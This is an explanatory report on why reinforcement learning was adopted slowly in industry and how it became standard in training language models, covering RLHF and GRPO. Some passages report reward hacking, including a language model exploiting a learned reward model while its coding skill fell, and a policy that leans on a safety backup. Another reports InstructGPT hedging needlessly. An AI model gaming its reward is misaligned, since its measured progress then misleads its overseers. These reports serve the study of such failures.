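| Total reward | −1,839 | −1,345 | −95 | −297 |

In simulation the learned controller cut costs by 18%, but on the real plant it cost 4% more than the rule-based controller and left the water colder. The small difference in cost may be chance, because the test lasted only three days and the two controllers started with different tank temperatures, but the temperature shortfall is harder to dismiss.

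The controller ran stably, but it never used the second gas unit and kept switching the tank between charging and discharging. It also did not exploit changing electricity prices, even in simulation. Lademann and colleagues blame this partly on the lack of forecasts and partly on the discount rate, γ. With 480 decisions a day and a γ of 0.99, for example, a saving made one day later would count for 0.8% of its value.

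The simulator also took a lot of work. Manufacturers often don't disclose how their equipment's built-in controls behave, and a plant changes as parts age or the owner adds new machines. Each change may require more adjustments and training. The Darmstadt factory exists for research and has more sensors than most plants, so the task would probably be harder in an ordinary factory.

Crites and Barto's elevator dispatcher of the 1990s beat its best rival by less than 3% in simulation, and the heating controller lost a much larger lead when it moved to a real plant. An elevator manufacturer could reasonably have wanted a test in a real building before spending money on the method.

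### When the environment is a person

People are harder to simulate than heating plants. Gazi and colleagues identify two recurring obstacles in health care, education and similar fields: the learning program gets few chances to interact with its environment, and that environment changes between deployments. They contrast this with a program that beat champion players of the racing game Gran Turismo. It trained entirely in the game and then raced with a fixed policy because the cars and tracks stayed the same.

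Their main example is HeartSteps, a phone app that encourages people to walk. At each decision point, the program sends a suggestion or sends nothing. It can't experiment freely, because people who get too many messages start to ignore them or delete the app. In the first trial, the researchers sent suggestions at random 60% of the time and recorded how many steps people took in the next half hour. This gave them data on both choices in many situations.

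In the second trial, a learning program made the decisions. The participants had mildly raised blood pressure, whereas those in the first trial were healthy, inactive adults, so the earlier data were useful but did not quite match the new population. Each person also produced too little data for a program to learn the long-term effects of its messages. The researchers therefore estimated those effects once from the first trial and added them to the reward, so that the program only had to solve a contextual bandit problem. They accepted some error to get estimates that varied less.

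The researchers also kept the probability of each choice away from 0 and 1. If a program takes every action at least 20% of the time, for example, no single importance weight can exceed 5, so the log remains useful for judging other policies. However, the program must then sometimes take an action estimated to be worse. By the fourth deployment, the researchers had also changed the messages and the people they wanted to reach, so they could not leave one program to learn for years.

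Pooling data from many users helps with the shortage, but it can bias the program toward the average person. It also complicates the analysis, because one person's results influence how the program treats the next, while standard statistical tests assume that people's records are independent. These difficulties, which faster computers do not remove, help explain why companies adopted bandits more readily than methods that plan ahead.

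### Getting what you asked for

Even with plenty of data and a good simulator, someone has to decide what to reward. Barto considers this a critical challenge, because an optimizer can find ways of earning reward that its designer never imagined. He compares the problem to the story of King Midas, whose golden touch turned his food and his daughter to gold. He also quotes Norbert Wiener, the founder of cybernetics, who wrote in 1964 of a magic charm that "grants what you ask for, not what you should have asked for".

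In a simulation, such literalness is mostly a nuisance. The designers of the circling bicycle rider could change its reward and start again. But a program that learns on a real machine may damage the machine or hurt someone before anyone notices the mistake. A policy trained in simulation can do the same once it controls a real machine.

Games come with a score, while a business usually wants several things that conflict. According to Dulac-Arnold and colleagues, much of the work of deploying reinforcement learning goes into deciding how to trade them off, and the owners of a system often don't know exactly what they want. Their experiments on safety used the simple formula

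reward = (1 − α) × task reward + α × number of safety limits respected

Suppose a fast walk earns a task reward of 1.0 per step but stays within only one of three limits, while a careful walk earns 0.6 and stays within all three. When α rises from 0.1 to 0.2, the fast walk's score stays at 1.0 and the careful walk's rises from 0.84 to 1.08. A small change in α, a number nobody can look up, therefore changes which walk the robot learns.

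The engineers in Darmstadt faced the same choice when they had to weigh cents per kilowatt-hour against water that was too cold. They used the behaviour of the existing rules as a guide to reasonable weights. Another approach is to keep safety out of the reward and treat it as a constraint:

maximize R(π) subject to Cₖ(π) ≤ Vₖ for every limit k

Here R is the return of policy π, Cₖ is how much the policy uses up or violates limit k, and Vₖ is the most the owner will accept. This removes the need for a trade-off, but someone still has to write down every limit. Dulac-Arnold and colleagues note that operators often take safety rules for granted and never state them, and that past records contain so few violations that a program can hardly learn the rules from them.

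Fast simulation makes reward design easier because developers can correct mistakes sooner. Rewards for walking humanoids often had more than 20 terms, covering details from posture to foot placement. Seo and colleagues used fewer than ten, partly because they could test a new version in 15 minutes. Reward design takes less work when a computer can check the results, as with code that has to pass tests, but few industrial processes can be checked this way.

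Barto takes some comfort in engineers having used optimization for centuries and learned to manage its risks. In Darmstadt, for instance, the old rules take over whenever the temperature in the storage tank leaves a safe range. Dulac-Arnold and colleagues recommend also giving the learner information about such limits, because otherwise it may find a policy that relies on the backup.

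## Did tools, expertise and funding hold adoption back?

Even a company with data, a simulator and a clear reward had good reasons to avoid reinforcement learning before the late 2010s. Deep networks made it unreliable, it needed specialists, and established methods often did nearly as well. Ready-made software was scarce, and research money was too at times, but largely because the field had few practical successes.

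### The same program, run ten times

A learning program uses a random number generator to set its network's first weights and pick exploratory actions. The number that starts the generator is called the seed. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning that Matters*, Henderson, Islam and colleagues (2018) ran one program ten times on HalfCheetah, a simulated two-legged robot that has to run, and changed only the seed. When they split the runs into two groups of five, the group averages differed significantly (p = 0.0016), as if they came from two different programs.

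A researcher who had labeled one group of runs "old method" and the other "new method" could have published an improvement that didn't exist. According to *How Many Random Seeds?* (2018), all the deep reinforcement learning papers that Henderson's team reviewed used five seeds or fewer. The experiment does not measure how often such false differences occur, because there are 126 ways to split ten runs into two groups of five.

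Results also depended on whose code was used. TRPO is a policy gradient method that limits how far the policy can move in one step. Three research groups' versions of it scored 1,939, 834 and 205 on HalfCheetah with the same network and settings. Changing the settings could also ruin a result. PPO, a simpler relative of TRPO, scored 2,790 on a one-legged robot called Hopper when the network had two layers of 64 units, but only 61 when the layers had 400 and 300 units. Multiplying every reward by the same positive number doesn't change which policy is best, yet DDPG, an actor-critic method, failed to learn in one test when that number was below 0.01.

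No algorithm was best on every task:

| Simulated robot | DDPG | TRPO | PPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | 5,037 | 1,255 | 3,043 |
| Hopper | 1,632 | 2,965 | 2,715 |
| Walker2d | 1,582 | 3,072 | 2,926 |
| Swimmer | 31 | 214 | 107 |

Some of these averages are very uncertain. The 95% interval for DDPG on HalfCheetah runs from 3,664 to 6,574. A company with a new problem could not have used the table to choose an algorithm and would have had to try several.

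### Six weeks to reproduce one algorithm

Alex Irpan, an engineer at Google Brain, recalled in *Deep Reinforcement Learning Doesn't Work Yet* (2018) that he had allowed two to three weeks to reproduce an algorithm from a published paper. He had relevant experience, and that paper's first author was an intern in the same laboratory, but the work took six weeks because of several software bugs. After he had fixed them, three runs out of ten still failed at balancing a pendulum, one of the easiest standard tasks, and he wrote that this failure rate "counts as working."

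Failures like these make bugs hard to find. Irpan would be confident that a supervised program had a bug if it did no better than chance, but when a reinforcement learning program failed, he couldn't tell whether the cause was a bug, poor settings or bad luck. If a correct program fails 30% of the time, one failed run is weak evidence of a bug, and a correct program will still fail three times in a row 2.7% of the time. The deep Q-network took about a week to train on each game, so three runs in a row would take three weeks.

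Irpan also looked for products that used deep reinforcement learning, and the best examples he found were two Google projects. One was the data centre cooling project, which at that stage relied on supervised learning. He thought the technology was probably not ready, but acknowledged that successful users might be keeping quiet. Both explanations were partly true, since Alibaba, Facebook and YouTube described working systems within about a year. Irpan limited his criticism to deep networks and was not confident that it applied to tables or linear formulas.

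### Which part of the program did the work?

Two years later, researchers at MIT and the investment firm Two Sigma examined why PPO did better than TRPO. PPO's best-known feature is clipping. Let ρ be the new policy's probability of an action divided by the old policy's, and A the action's estimated advantage. PPO then maximizes the average of

min( ρA, clip(ρ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) A )

where "clip" keeps ρ within the given range. Suppose ε is 0.2 and an action with a positive advantage had a probability of 10%. The program gains from raising it to 12%, but anything above that brings no further benefit. This is meant to stop the policy from changing too much at once.

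Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2020), in *Implementation Matters in Deep Policy Gradients*, found nine other features in PPO's standard code that its paper barely mentioned or left out. For example, the code divided rewards by a running measure of their spread, set the first weights in a particular way and reduced the step size during training. The team removed such details from PPO and added them to TRPO, training at least 80 agents for each result:

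| Version | Walker2d | Hopper | Humanoid |
|---|---|---|---|
| TRPO | 2,791 | 2,043 | 586 |
| TRPO with the extra details | 3,050 | 2,466 | 1,030 |
| PPO without them | 2,735 | 2,142 | 674 |
| PPO with them | 3,292 | 2,513 | 806 |

Adding the implementation details raised the score on Walker2d by up to 557 points, while switching the algorithm changed it by at most 242. Without clipping, PPO scored 831 on Humanoid, slightly more than with clipping, but it scored 425 points lower on Walker2d. Clipping therefore helped on some tasks, but a programmer who built PPO from its paper alone would have missed much of what made it work.

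### Has it become more reliable?

In 2020 Chen Tessler, a researcher at the Technion in Israel, replied to Irpan in *Deep Reinforcement Learning Works*, arguing that new algorithms had tackled most of the problems on Irpan's list. Studies of reliability were less encouraging. *What Matters In On-Policy Reinforcement Learning?* (2020) took more than 250,000 experiments to compare the choices a programmer has to make, and found that results depended surprisingly heavily on the actions the policy favours before it has learned anything.

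Agarwal, Schwarzer and colleagues (2021), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice*, trained five well-known algorithms 100 times each on a set of 26 Atari games. Published results for these games mostly came from three or five runs, but measuring the median score reliably took 50 to 100. Some published rankings were probably wrong. The CURL algorithm had appeared to beat another called DER, largely because CURL's developers used a more generous scoring method. When the team scored both the same way, DER came out ahead. More runs would help, but even five on each of more than 50 Atari games can take over 1,000 days of graphics processor time. The team therefore recommended reporting the range of uncertainty and averaging the middle half of the scores, which gives a stable figure with fewer runs.

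The difficulty has persisted. *Hyperparameters in Reinforcement Learning and How To Tune Them* (2023) found that settings chosen using one random seed can do badly on others. *The Cross-environment Hyperparameter Setting Benchmark for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) ran the deep Q-network 250 times for each setting. In a simple moon-landing game, with one step size, most runs went well but a few went very badly, so a researcher who tried three seeds would probably have seen only good runs.

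Language models have a similar problem with testing. In *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning*, Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2025) tested nine models 20 times each and found that scores on small mathematics tests varied by 5 to 15 percentage points depending on the random seed. One of the tests has only 30 questions, so a single answer is worth 3.3 points. Other researchers had reported gains from using reinforcement learning on small models already trained on worked solutions, but most of those gains were too small to distinguish from chance.

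Training itself can be much steadier in language models. *Correctness vs Efficiency* (2026) repeated its training of code-writing models with three seeds. The share of problems solved at the first attempt typically varied by half a percentage point or less for a 32-billion-parameter model, and by about one point for a 7-billion-parameter model. Three seeds are few, but HalfCheetah's results varied far more. It probably helps that these models could already write code before reinforcement learning began, whereas a robot's network starts from random weights.

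### What a company had to build for itself

The learning rule is the easy part to program, since Q-learning takes only a few lines. The hard part is connecting it to a business. Facebook's Horizon, a platform that the company built for its own products and released to the public, is a good record of what this involves. Gauci, Conti and colleagues (2018), in *Horizon*, describe the steps:

1. The product records each decision: the situation, the available actions, the chosen action and the probability of choosing it. The reward may arrive hours or days later, so another program has to match it to the decision.
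2. A data program pairs each decision with the situation that followed, because Q-learning needs both.
3. Another program puts the inputs on a common scale, so that an account's age in days doesn't swamp a number between 0 and 1.
4. During training, Horizon estimates from the old records how the new policy would perform. On one Facebook dataset it predicted 1.5 to 1.8 times the reward of the existing system.
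5. The finished network goes out to thousands of machines, which record new decisions for the next round of training.

Horizon also let engineers change the reward without rebuilding the data. It stored each result, such as comments or messages sent, separately and calculated the reward from weights the engineer supplied. None of the four other packages Gauci and colleagues compared with Horizon could estimate a new policy's performance from old records.

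Horizon relied on other people's software, most of it recent:

| Job | What Horizon used | Year of publication |
|---|---|---|
| Processing large logs | Spark | 2010 |
| Training neural networks | PyTorch | 2017 |
| Running them on many machines | Caffe2 | 2017 |
| Estimating a policy's performance from logs | Importance sampling | 1952 |
| | Doubly robust methods | 2011 and 2016 |
| Testing the algorithms | OpenAI Gym | 2016 |

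In 2000 a company could buy a database and a general neural network package, but it had to write nearly everything else itself. Importance sampling was the only item in the table that already existed, and engineers would have had to program it from the formula.

This made projects expensive but not impossible. IBM and New York State had spent about $9 million on the state's tax system when it went live in 2009, before any of the software in the table existed. Engineers also had to judge whether a problem suited reinforcement learning, which software could not do for them. Gauci and colleagues warned that engineers new to the field could easily set up the wrong problem, then waste time adjusting settings that had nothing to do with the fault. That is why Facebook built its tool to let engineers check the problem first.

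### Specialists and rivals

In the 2022 survey *Reinforcement Learning in Practice*, Li wrote that companies had not widely adopted the technology partly because it required expertise. Standard algorithms still needed a specialist to tune them, and the subject was much harder to learn than deep learning. Managers also needed to understand some of it to judge a proposal. Li thought specialists could lead projects in areas where many AI researchers already worked, such as recommendations, but that in a field like drug design it was more practical for chemists to lead and bring in reinforcement learning experts for part of the work.

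Li also pointed to competition from established methods. Recommendation systems already used supervised learning, while robotics, transport and supply chains had optimal control and operations research. Reinforcement learning had to beat these methods, probably by a clear margin, before anyone would switch. Industry had embraced deep learning after its success in image and speech recognition, but Li saw no equivalent "killer application" for reinforcement learning. Li mentioned InstructGPT, the forerunner of ChatGPT, only briefly.

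Irpan gave examples of other methods that outperformed deep reinforcement learning. In 2012, researchers controlled simulated robots in close to real time with a method that plans each movement as it goes and needs no training. Standard tree search also easily outscored the deep Q-network on Atari games. Both comparisons are scientifically unfair because the other methods could use the simulator to look ahead, but that doesn't matter to a company with a good simulator, which can do the same. Irpan also noted that Boston Dynamics, a well-known robot maker, mostly used classical control methods at the time.

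The methods can also work together. Facebook's notification system sends a message if the value of sending it exceeds the value of dropping it by more than a threshold. Engineers adjusted the threshold with a PID controller, a standard tool from control engineering, to keep the number of messages close to the old level.

### When a small gain isn't worth having

Suppose a delivery company spends $10 million a year on fuel. A learned routing policy would cost $1 million to develop and $100,000 a year to maintain. It would also have a 5% chance each year of failing badly and costing the company $5 million, an expected annual loss of $250,000.

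| | Saves 3% | Saves 10% |
|---|---|---|
| Fuel saved per year | $300,000 | $1,000,000 |
| Maintenance | −$100,000 | −$100,000 |
| Expected cost of failures | −$250,000 | −$250,000 |
| Net result per year | −$50,000 | $650,000 |
| Time to recover the $1 million | Never | About 18 months |

The company is right to turn down the policy that saves 3%, even though it is better than the existing one. Crites and Barto's elevator dispatcher may have been a similar case. It beat its best rival by less than 3%. Its lead over the kind of system many buildings used was much larger, but nobody knew how often the dispatcher would fail in a real building.

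The same percentage improvement is worth more to a larger company. At a company with $10 billion a year at stake, a gain of 0.17%, as in one of Meta's advertising tests, comes to $17 million a year. An internet company can also try a new policy on a small share of its users and switch it off within minutes, which limits the damage if it fails. Large internet companies therefore had more reason to adopt reinforcement learning than a factory or an elevator manufacturer, even with the same software and equally good engineers.

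### Unfashionable but not unfunded

Barto and Sutton recall that few people took their field seriously. "It had been dismissed, actually, by many people," Barto said in Axios' *Pioneers of reinforcement learning named Turing award winners*. At times he could not get funding because he would not switch to a more fashionable topic.

Barto's work nevertheless had public support for decades. He discusses the role of the Air Force and the US National Science Foundation (NSF) in Communications of the ACM's *Federal Funding of Academic Research*. NSF's *AI pioneers Andrew Barto and Richard Sutton win 2024 Turing Award* lists six of its programmes that paid for his research, on subjects from robotics to neuroscience. The agency has an interest in claiming credit, but the list is consistent with Barto's account, because a researcher whose subject is unfashionable has to apply under other headings.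 In Canada, Sutton became a professor at the University of Alberta in 2003 with a budget of $6.75 million, according to iCORE, an Alberta research fund. The university contributed $2.7 million of this.

Gaps in funding probably slowed the research, though nobody can say by how much. The grants paid mainly for basic science. Testing an elevator dispatcher in a real building would have required a manufacturer's money and permission, and a larger university grant would not have removed the need for permission.

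### From telephone companies to DeepMind

Sutton worked for telephone companies for about 13 of the 17 years from 1985 to 2002. The Canadian Encyclopedia's *Richard Sutton* lists him at GTE from 1985 to 1994 and at AT&T Labs from 1998 to 2002. All four people who wrote the 1999 policy gradient paper were at AT&T Labs, including Satinder Singh, who had helped design the program for allocating mobile phone channels.

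AT&T thus employed some of the world's leading experts, one of whom had worked on a problem from its own industry, so ignorance is a poor explanation for the delay, at least at large telephone companies. But research scientists don't run the network. They can publish a theorem without persuading the engineers who would have to install and maintain a new system, and those engineers already had methods that worked.

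DeepMind started in London in 2010 with private money and made reinforcement learning central to its research, so its investors took the risk before there was a striking result. Google bought the company in January 2014, about a month after the first Atari paper, and then supplied more computing power than any university could. Sutton joined DeepMind in June 2017, according to MDWiki's *Richard S. Sutton*, and kept his professorship.

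### Cause or effect?

Li described the problem as a loop. Without a killer application, managers don't appreciate the technology, so they provide too little money and too few people. This slows research and adoption, which makes a killer application less likely. The loop explains why a delay can last, but not why it starts or ends. Neural networks for images and speech were stuck in a similar loop and got out of it years earlier.

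OpenAI Gym, Horizon and most of the large investment came after the Atari results. Software and money were therefore lacking before 2013 partly because the field had few impressive results to show. DeepMind's early funding is the main exception, and suggests that more patient investors could have brought the breakthrough forward somewhat. They could not have brought it forward to 2000 without much faster computers.

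Unreliable training independently delayed adoption, but mainly after 2013. The experiments by Henderson's team and its successors all concern deep networks, which few companies would have considered before then. The specialist work each project required and strong competition did more to hold back the older methods. Both applied to the elevator dispatcher, which never got beyond simulation.

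## How did reinforcement learning become standard in training language models?

Reinforcement learning became a normal part of training language models between OpenAI's InstructGPT in 2022 and DeepSeek-R1 in 2025. The core learning rule is a version of REINFORCE, which dates from 1992. It worked well for language models mainly because they had already learned enough from text that some of their first attempts were good and could be reinforced.

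### A language model as a policy

A language model takes in a piece of text and gives a probability for every token, a word or part of a word, that could come next. To write an answer, a program draws a token according to these probabilities, adds it to the text and runs the model again. In the first stage of training, called pretraining, developers adjust the model's weights until it predicts the next token well across a huge collection of web pages and books. Pretraining resembles supervised learning, because the text itself shows which token was right.

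A language model is already a policy in the textbook's sense. The state is the text so far, and the action is the next token. The next state is that text plus the new token, so the model doesn't need to learn how the environment responds. The final token receives a reward after a person or program judges the complete answer, and every earlier token receives 0.

Suppose the model has to work out 17 × 3. It might write "17 × 3 = 51" or "17 × 3 = 41". If the first answer earns a reward of 1 and the second earns 0, a policy gradient method makes the tokens of the first answer more likely. The probability of a whole answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, so its logarithm is a sum:

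log π(answer) = log π(token 1) + log π(token 2) + …

The term ∇π/π in REINFORCE is the gradient of log π. Adding up this gradient over the tokens gives the same update as treating the whole answer as a single action. All the tokens share the credit, including those in a false start that the model later corrected.

### Learning what people prefer

Checking 17 × 3 is easy, but nobody has a formula for a good letter of apology. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, worked on this problem with Atari games and simulated robots. A person watched two clips of the agent's behaviour, each one or two seconds long, and picked the better one. A neural network then learned to give each clip a score r that predicted these choices:

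P(first clip preferred) = e^r₁ / (e^r₁ + e^r₂)

If the clips score 3 and 1, the network predicts an 88% chance that the person will choose the first. If the person chooses the second, training lowers the first score and raises the second. Statisticians have used this formula since 1952, and chess ratings predict results in much the same way. Christiano and colleagues also assumed that people answer at random 10% of the time, which lowers the predicted chance to 84%.

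The agent learned at the same time, using the predicted scores as its reward, so its reward kept changing. Christiano and colleagues chose policy gradient methods because these had worked with changing rewards before. People had to judge less than 1% of the agent's experience, which took between 30 minutes and five hours per task. With about an hour of feedback, a simulated robot learned to do a backflip, for which it was unclear how to write a reward by hand.

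The formula assumes that people judge a clip only by what happens in it. *SP3O* (2026) notes that most later work kept this assumption, although Knox and colleagues challenged it in 2022. If two clips show a walking robot making equal progress, but one ends with the robot about to fall, a viewer will prefer the other.

Other researchers applied the method to text, especially to summaries. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, extended it to almost any request that OpenAI's customers might make. They started with GPT-3, a pretrained model that tended to continue a text when the user wanted it to follow an instruction. They trained it in three steps:

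1. About 40 contractors wrote good answers, and the model learned to imitate them. This step used about 13,000 prompts (requests to the model).
2. For 33,000 prompts, contractors ranked between four and nine answers. A ranking of nine answers contains 36 pairs, and a separate reward model learned from these pairs with the formula above.
3. The language model answered 31,000 prompts, the reward model scored the answers, and PPO adjusted the language model's weights.

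Ouyang and colleagues described the last step as a bandit problem in which the model responds to a random prompt, the reward model scores the response, and the episode ends.

They also subtracted a penalty from the score:

reward = r(x,y) − β log [ π(y|x) / π₀(y|x) ]

Here x is the prompt, y is the answer, π is the model in training and π₀ is the model as it was after the first step. If training has made an answer 100 times more likely than it was under π₀, the logarithm of that ratio is about 4.6, so with β at 0.1 the penalty is 0.46. The change is worthwhile only if the answer scores at least that much better than the alternatives. The penalty is there because the reward model learned from answers like those the original model gave, and its scores become less reliable as new answers differ more from those. Researchers who learn a policy from a fixed log of past decisions keep it close to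 the policy that made those decisions for a similar reason.

The main result was that contractors preferred the answers of an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters to those of the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion. When both models had 175 billion parameters, contractors preferred InstructGPT's answer 85% of the time, or 71% if GPT-3's prompt included worked examples.

The small model had also learned from the contractors' written answers, so comparing it with the large model does not isolate the effect of reinforcement learning. Ouyang and colleagues also tested the stages separately. GPT-3 alone did worst, a well-designed prompt helped, supervised training helped more, and reinforcement learning gave the best results. A second group of contractors, who had supplied none of the training data, had similar preferences.

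The reinforcement learning step for the largest model took about 1.6% as much computing as pretraining GPT-3. A company that had already pretrained a model could therefore greatly improve its product at little extra cost. Few of the industrial projects of the 1990s and 2000s had offered such a clear gain.

### Rewards that a computer can check

Human judgments are slow to collect, and a reward model trained on them can be wrong. In mathematics and programming, a computer can often check the result directly. *DeepSeek-R1* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025) describes how the Chinese company DeepSeek trained a language model with rewards based on such checks, known as verifiable rewards.

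DeepSeek's engineers trained DeepSeek-R1-Zero from a pretrained model of 671 billion parameters, without giving it example solutions. The training questions included 26,000 mathematics problems and 17,000 programming problems. For mathematics problems, a program compared the model's final answer with the known answer and gave a reward of 1 if they matched and 0 if they didn't. For programming problems, it ran the model's code against a set of tests. The engineers left out mathematical proofs because it was hard to determine whether they were correct. The model also earned a reward for putting its reasoning between the required markers, but the reward did not depend on how it reasoned.

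Guo and colleagues avoided learned reward models for these problems because a language model can learn to exploit them in long training. They saw this happen with a reward model for helpfulness, whose scores kept rising while the language model got worse at programming contests. They therefore used rewards from learned models only in the final 400 of the 1,700 steps in the last stage of training the finished model, DeepSeek-R1.

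Ouyang and colleagues suspected a milder version of the same problem in InstructGPT. They had told contractors to favour answers that admitted uncertainty, and the model sometimes hedged even when a question had a fairly clear answer.

### One correct answer out of four

InstructGPT's algorithm, PPO, usually needs a critic that estimates the return from each partial answer. For a language model, the critic is typically another network of about the same size, which takes a lot of memory and computing. Estimating the return is also difficult, because a model may write something wrong and correct it a thousand tokens later. DeepSeek used group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which replaces the critic with a comparison between several answers to the same question.

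If the rewards for a group of answers are r₁, r₂ and so on, the advantage of answer i is

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − average reward) / standard deviation of the rewards

Suppose the model answers a question four times and only one answer is correct. The average reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.433.

| Answer | Reward | Reward minus average | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 1 | 0.75 | 1.73 |
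| Each of the three wrong ones | 0 | −0.25 | −0.58 |

The update makes every token of the correct answer more likely, with a weight of 1.73, and every token of the wrong answers less likely, with a weight of −0.58. If two answers had been correct, the advantages would have been 1 and −1, so a correct answer gets more weight when correct answers are rarer. If all four answers are right or all four are wrong, every advantage is 0 and the question provides no information about which answers to prefer. DeepSeek used 16 answers per question and 32 questions per step.

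Much of this is REINFORCE with a baseline, where the baseline is the average reward of the group. GRPO multiplies the advantage by the ratio π/π_old, where π_old is the version of the model that wrote the answers. The gradient of this ratio is ∇π/π_old. At the first update after the answers are written, π and π_old are still equal, so the gradient is ∇π/π, exactly as in 1992. The other parts came later:

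| Part of the update | Where it comes from |
|---|---|
| Reward multiplied by ∇π/π | REINFORCE, 1992 |
| Subtracting a baseline | REINFORCE, 1992 |
| Clipping, which limits the benefit of changing the policy | PPO, 2017 |
| Penalty for drifting from an earlier model | Already used in InstructGPT, 2022 |
| Average of a group as the baseline, divided by the group's spread | GRPO, 2024 |

DeepSeek weakened the clipping in the first reinforcement learning stage of DeepSeek-R1 by setting the clipping range ε to 10, so the upper limit applied only to tokens that had become more than 11 times as likely. It put no limit on how far the probability of tokens in bad answers could fall. Guo and colleagues found that a low ε cut off the learning signal for many tokens, while a high one could make training unstable.

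Guo and colleagues also compared GRPO with PPO on mathematics problems, using a smaller model. PPO did considerably worse when λ was 0.95, the usual setting, but nearly matched GRPO when they raised it to 1. With λ at 1, PPO learns from the actual result, as Monte Carlo methods do. They tried to copy AlphaGo's combination of tree search and a value network, but this failed to improve the model over repeated rounds. A text can continue in far more ways than a chess game, and they could not train a value network that judged partial answers well enough.

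### What DeepSeek-R1 gained

DeepSeek-R1-Zero's score on the AIME, an American mathematics competition for strong high school students, rose from 15.6% to 77.9% during training. Taking the most common of 64 answers to each question raised the score to 86.7%. The model's reasoning also became much longer, and words such as "wait" and "mistake" became five to seven times as frequent, although the engineers had not asked for either change. Longer reasoning that caught errors earned more reward, so training reinforced it.

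The table compares the model with DeepSeek-V3, a conventional chat model that DeepSeek built on the same pretrained model. It also shows DeepSeek-R1, whose training alternated between supervised learning and reinforcement learning.

| Test | DeepSeek-V3 | DeepSeek-R1-Zero | DeepSeek-R1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024, mathematics | 39.2% | 77.9% | 79.8% |
| LiveCodeBench, programming problems | 36.2% | 50.0% | 65.9% |
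| GPQA Diamond, graduate-level science | 59.1% | 75.8% | 71.5% |
| SWE-bench Verified, repairing real software | 42.0% | 43.2% | 49.2% |
| IFEval, following instructions about format | 86.1% | 46.6% | 83.3% |
| AlpacaEval 2.0, general requests | 70.0% | 24.7% | 87.6% |

Pure reinforcement learning improved the model most on tasks where a program could check the answer. The exception was software repair, where testing took so long that DeepSeek had not used reinforcement learning much. The model's score for following instructions fell below the pretrained model's 58.6%, and it sometimes mixed English and Chinese in one answer.

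To make a usable product, DeepSeek trained the model on thousands of readable example solutions, then on about 800,000 more examples. The model had written most of these itself, and a program or another model had checked its work. A final stage added rewards for helpfulness and safety. DeepSeek-V3 provided the helpfulness preferences by comparing pairs of answers in place of human contractors.

Some of the mathematics scores could be high because the model had already seen the problems on the internet. However, DeepSeek-R1 solved 75% of the 2025 AIME problems, which appeared after its training. The reinforcement learning for DeepSeek-R1-Zero took a little over eight days on 512 graphics processors. Renting them would cost about $202,000, excluding pretraining and earlier experiments.

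### How far does more computing help?

Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, used more than 400,000 hours of graphics processor time to study how results improve with longer training. They mostly trained a model with 8 billion parameters on mathematics problems and tested it on 1,000 similar problems that they had held back. The share of correct answers, R, followed an S-shaped curve:

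R = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid/C)^B)

R₀ is the starting score, A is the ceiling and C is the amount of computing. C_mid is the amount of computing needed to reach half of the possible gain, and B sets how steeply the curve rises. For example, if the score starts at 0.21, the ceiling is 0.61, C_mid is 2,000 hours and B is 2, the score is 0.41 after 2,000 hours, 0.53 after 4,000, 0.59 after 8,000 and 0.60 after 16,000. The last doubling takes another 8,000 hours and adds less than two percentage points.

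A curve fitted to the first half of a run usually predicted the second half well. In the largest run, data from the first 50,000 hours predicted the results up to 100,000 hours. Three repeated runs had ceilings within about 0.02 of each other. These results were far steadier than those from the simulated robots of 2018, so a laboratory could test an idea cheaply before paying for a long run.

Khatri and colleagues also tested which details matter. The software that writes the answers and the software that trains the model calculate slightly different probabilities, which distorts the ratio π/π_old. Calculating the last layer more precisely raised the ceiling from 0.52 to 0.61. Dividing the advantages by their spread made little difference. Dr. GRPO, another variant, omits this division to avoid a bias, according to *Supervised Reinforcement Learning* (2025).

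The best recipe used a loss that Khatri and colleagues call a form of REINFORCE. The loss multiplies each token's update by the ratio π/π_old, up to a cap. This correction is necessary because the answers may come from a version of the model up to eight updates old. YouTube's recommender used the same kind of ratio to learn from older choices.

The ceiling may matter less in practice than the formula suggests. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026) points out that the curve usually flattens only after far more training than most researchers can afford. Several other studies from 2026 fit a simpler rule in which every doubling of computing adds the same amount to the score. Both rules fitted the observed results almost perfectly, so results from the middle of the curve can't show how high the ceiling is. Predictions were reliable for up to twice the computing in mathematics but less reliable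 in programming and planning.

Reinforcement learning has also taken a growing share of total computing, from 1.6% for InstructGPT to 3.75% for DeepSeek-R1-Zero, by Khatri and colleagues' figures. They also report that OpenAI used more than ten times as much computing for reinforcement learning in its reasoning model o3 as in the earlier o1, and that xAI made a similar increase from Grok-3 to Grok-4. In *The State of Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning*, Raschka writes that o3 used ten times the training compute of o1, without limiting the figure to reinforcement learning. Neither account gives reinforcement learning's share of the total for these models.

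In 2016 the AI researcher Yann LeCun compared machine learning to a cake in which learning from unlabelled data was the cake and reinforcement learning was the cherry on top. The RLHF Book's *Lecture 5* suggests that reinforcement learning may now use a larger share of computing than this comparison implied, because companies also use it to train models to act as agents.

### Why was adoption so fast?

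The most important advantage was the starting policy. A model with random weights and a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens would write a correct ten-token answer about once in 10⁴⁷ attempts, so it would never receive a reward. A pretrained model that solves a problem 15.6% of the time has a 93% chance of producing at least one correct answer in 16 attempts. That chance falls to 15% for a problem it solves 1% of the time, and to 0.16% for one it solves once in 10,000 attempts. *Supervised Reinforcement Learning* calls the lack of any correct attempt on difficult questions a critical challenge. DAPO, a later variant of GRPO, leaves such questions out.

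DeepSeek's early experiments support this explanation. Reinforcement learning did not meaningfully improve the AIME scores of two smaller models, with 7 billion and 16 billion parameters, which tended to repeat themselves as their answers got longer. It worked with models of 32 billion parameters and more. It also worked with a 7-billion-parameter model that specialised in mathematics, so size was not the only factor. That model reached 22.3% on the AIME, compared with 7.9% for a conventionally trained version.

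Reinforcement learning on text also avoids most of the obstacles that held back industrial projects. A heating plant has to run for days before its owner knows whether a policy is good, and no simulator matches it exactly. A language model can answer the same question 16 times in parallel, restart from the same state and make mistakes without damaging anything. Its practice problems are the same kind of text that users will later send. A program supplies the reward for mathematics and code. For other requests, people can compare two answers without defining what makes one better.

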